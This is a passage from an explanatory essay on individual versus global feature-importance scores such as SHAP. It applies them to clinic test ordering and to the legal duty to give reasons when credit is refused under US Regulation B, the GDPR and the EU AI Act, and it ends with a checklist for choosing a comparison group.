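| No further tests | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Marker A for everyone | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Gene test for everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Gene test for everyone, then marker A for carriers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last option is the cheapest, and it is better than no further tests as long as the gene test costs less than 0.45. The gene test is valuable partly because it shows whom to test next.

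The same condition rules out any score that needs the marker's own value. Suppose the markers are normally distributed instead of being +1 or −1. A carrier's SHAP value for marker A is still three quarters of the marker's value, so it is 1.5 for a carrier whose marker is 2 and 0 for a carrier whose marker is average. Until the clinic pays for the test, these two carriers have the same file and it cannot tell them apart. The test lowers the expected error by 1 for both.

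Averaging absolute SHAP values separately for past carriers and past non-carriers does not give a reduction in error, so we cannot compare the result with the cost. The average for non-carriers is also above zero, even though marker A is useless for them. The advantage of this method is that it requires only the new patient's carrier status.

Among the individual scores, the dispersion part of LUCID meets the condition because it depends only on the patient's other features. But it describes the fitted model, so a clinic should use it to order tests only if the model predicts well.

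### Reasons for refusing credit

Some decisions about individuals come with a legal duty to explain them. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application has to give specific reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can mention length of residence without adding that it was too short.

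For systems that score applications with points, the commentary describes two ways to select the reasons. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The commentary also allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to either.

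The two averages can produce different reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and a lender refuses an applicant with 80 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just above the pass mark | Gap to all applicants | Gap to those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 40 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Income | 20 | 26 | 31 | 6 | 11 |
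| Existing debts | 25 | 28 | 32 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 122 | 102 | 42 | 22 |

A lender that states two reasons would name the payment record and the length of credit history under the first method, and income and existing debts under the second. In this example, people who barely pass tend to have a weak record and make up for it with a good income and low debts. The applicant has the same weak record but not the good income. Both notices would be accurate and follow the commentary.

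The two methods are Shapley values with different comparison groups. A scorecard that adds up points has no interactions, so each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average, which is the gap with its sign reversed. So when the lender chooses an average, it is choosing a comparison group, as *The Explanation Game* describes.

A more complex model does not have separate points for each factor, so the lender needs an attribution method, and the leak described earlier becomes a legal problem. Suppose a lender's model works like the clinic's, scoring employees by income and self-employed people by the turnover of their business account. The lender refuses an employee with a low income and a low account turnover, and the usual Shapley values assign three quarters of the low score to income and one quarter to turnover. The notice would then list turnover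 as the second reason, although the model ignores it for employees. Comparing the applicant only with other employees removes turnover from the notice.

Other parts of the commentary already tie the reasons to how an applicant was refused. If a lender first scores an application and then has a person review it, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If a single factor such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. A ranking of factors over all applicants could not supply either kind of reason.

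These rules are current. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the three main changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, and none concerns the reasons for refusal. The commentary that the Federal Reserve publishes still allows both comparison groups.

### Explanations in EU law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

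According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain the profile it actually used, even if it reported a different result to the customer.

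The Court also suggested telling people the extent to which different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who would have received a loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower.

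A carrier in the clinic with a high marker A would learn from such an explanation that a low marker A would have changed her score from +1 to −1, and that no value of marker B would have changed it. Marker B would appear as a contributor in her Shapley values. The first explanation is more useful to a person who wants to contest a decision.

Counterfactual explanations also require someone to choose which changes to report. The refused applicant with 80 points could have passed with 20 more points for payment record, or with 12 more for income and 8 more for existing debts.

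Article 86 of the EU AI Act separately gives people the right to ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision about them and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

In December 2026 this right is formally in force but has little practical effect. *Article 113* of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National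 Law Review.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that Article 86 will take practical effect from the later date. This seems right, because the postponed rules include the one that classifies a system as high-risk, and the right to an explanation depends on that classification. The Digital Omnibus also exempts most high-risk systems in use before that date from the Act until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

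Consumer loans fall under a different law. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive provides it for credit assessments. Borrowers can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II consumer credit legislation for the digital age*). Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Two days later, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* reported that implementation still varied between countries.

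Górski doubts that technical explanations can satisfy such rights at all. Saying that an applicant's age contributed 40% to a refusal describes the model but does not show that the lender was entitled to refuse. Górski therefore argues for a broad right that includes a legal justification of the decision.

The distinction is sound, but a justification alone would not be enough. A lender could write a convincing one using factors that played no part in the decision, and the Court guards against this by insisting on the procedure actually applied. An attribution can also help someone challenge a decision, even when it identifies a factor they cannot change. A person who learns that age lowered their score, for example, can complain of discrimination.

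### Should one always use individual scores?

Analysts can average individual scores later but cannot recover them from the average, which is a reason to always compute the most individual score available. There are four objections to this rule, and the first applies to every kind of importance score.

An importance score does not measure the effect of changing a feature. Suppose a model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every $10,000 of income, and the average income is $50,000. With no interactions, the attribution for income is −2 for an applicant with $40,000, 0 for one with $50,000 and +6 for one with $80,000. A $10,000 raise would add 2 points to each applicant's score. As Lu and Ishwaran warn, a negative SHAP value does not imply that increasing the feature would lower the outcome.

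*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% treated the results as facts about the data rather than about the model. These papers typically claimed that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome, or that one feature matters more to the outcome than another.

Ragodos and colleagues tested such claims on simulated data in which the true relationship was linear. SHAP and LIME typically failed to match the true effects, often getting even the sign wrong, and did worse with more features. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. As in the income example, SHAP values don't match because each one is the effect multiplied by the feature's difference from its average.

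Dividing each SHAP value by that distance improves the match. In the income example, the result is 2 for the first and third applicants but undefined for the second, because both the SHAP value and the distance are zero. Ragodos and colleagues still advise against using these methods to confirm hypotheses about data and recommend them only for suggesting hypotheses to test.

Even a correct slope may not be a causal effect. A drug that removed CA19-9 from the blood would lower any risk score that uses the marker, without affecting the tumour. Working out what a patient should change therefore takes an experiment or a causal model. For a lender's decision, the lender's model is enough to show what would change the outcome, because the decision depends on the inputs whatever their causes.

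This objection limits the uses of both kinds of score, since a global score is no better as an estimate of an effect.

### Fewer people in each group

The second objection is that finer groups contain fewer people, so their scores are less certain. Suppose the reduction in squared error from measuring marker A has a standard deviation of 2 across the patients in a group. To distinguish an average reduction of 1 from a cost of 0.6, the 95% interval must extend less than 0.4 to either side, which takes about 100 patients in the group. Dividing patients by three yes-or-no traits makes eight groups and requires about 800 patients if the groups are equally large. Ten traits make 1,024 groups and require about 100,000 patients.

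Smoothing across similar patients reduces these numbers, but it brings back some of the averaging.

An importance estimate should condition only on features that could change the decision. Suppose testing for marker A costs 0.6 and is worth 1.1 to carriers over 60 and 0.9 to younger carriers. Both groups should have the test, so splitting carriers by age only widens the intervals around the estimates. If a group's interval includes the cost, the clinic can use the estimate for a larger group that contains that group, and collect more data if the choice matters enough.

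### Groups found by searching

The third objection concerns groups that an analyst picks after seeing the results. Suppose marker A were equally useful to everybody, with a true importance of 0.5, and an analyst divided 1,000 patients into 20 groups of 50. With the same standard deviation of 2, each group's estimate would have a standard error of 0.28. The highest of the 20 estimates would average about 1.03, and about seven would exceed the testing cost of 0.6. The best group would look as promising as the carriers do in the clinic's real model, yet testing its members would lose 0.1 per patient.

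Sechidis, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *WATCH* that findings about how well a drug works in subgroups of trial patients rarely replicate. Sponsors choose a trial's size to detect an effect across all its patients, which leaves too few in each subgroup for reliable conclusions. But they also quote a warning against routinely dismissing subgroup results, because a treatment may really work differently in some patients.

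One workflow for drug companies starts before anyone sees the results. The team lists the patient characteristics that might matter, usually no more than 10 to 15, and rates the existing evidence for each as none, low, moderate or high. When the data arrive, the team first runs an overall test of whether the treatment effect varies between patients. If the evidence for variation is weak, the team treats differences between subgroups with caution. Specialists from several fields then judge whether the findings make sense.

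Sechidis and colleagues also describe a published checklist, called ICEMAN, for judging a subgroup finding. It covers whether the researchers predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, how well a test rules out chance, how many characteristics the researchers tried, and whether they cut a continuous measurement at an arbitrary point.

The same checks apply to importance scores. Carrier status would do well on them, because the biology of CA19-9 gives a reason to expect the difference and the variant is either present or absent. A region that an algorithm found by searching 57 features would do badly until it held up in new data. In the example with 20 groups, estimates from new patients in the best group would average 0.5, and the clinic would see its mistake.

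### No natural comparison group

The last objection is that everyone belongs to many groups, and a feature's importance can differ between them. A patient may be a carrier, a smoker and 62 years old. Marker A might have an importance of 1 among carriers, 0.7 among smokers and 0.4 among people in their sixties, and no fact about the patient makes one of these groups the right one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

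Conditioning on all the other features fails when two tests are near-perfect copies of each other, because both would score almost zero and the clinic would order neither.

When a clinic decides whether to order a test for a patient, it should judge the test's importance conditional on what is already in the patient's file. If two tests give the same information and neither result is on file, the first is worth ordering, but once its result is on file, the second is not. The clinic should measure importance within the narrowest group of patients, defined by information in the file, that has enough data for a useful interval estimate.

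The right comparison group for explaining a refusal depends on what the applicant wants to know. Someone who asks why other people got the loan should be compared with those who just passed. Someone who suspects an error in their file may learn more from a comparison with all applicants, which highlights unusually low values. If the lender raises its pass mark, the group who just passed changes, so the reasons based on that group can change even when the applicant's record and the scorecard stay the same.

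So the choice of group need not be arbitrary even when there is no natural one, but whoever makes it should state which group they chose, because a lender could otherwise pick the one that gives the least awkward reasons. Running both comparisons is an easy check. A reason that appears in both is more robust, and in the example above neither of the top two reasons appears in both.

### Choosing a score

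1. Write down the action that depends on the score. If it will be the same for everybody, use a global score.
2. Decide whether the question is about a fitted model, about what a feature could add to prediction, or about the effect of changing something. For the effect of a change on a person, use an experiment or a causal model instead of an importance score.
3. List what will be known about the person when the decision is made, and use only those features as context. For ordering a test, this excludes the test's own result.
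4. Keep the few context features that have a prior reason to matter, and choose them before looking at the results.
5. Estimate the importance in each context in the same units as the cost of acting, with an interval. Where the interval includes the cost, use a broader group.
6. Check any context that came from a search on data that the search did not use.
7. When explaining a decision to the person it affects, name the comparison group and check whether another reasonable group would change the main reasons.
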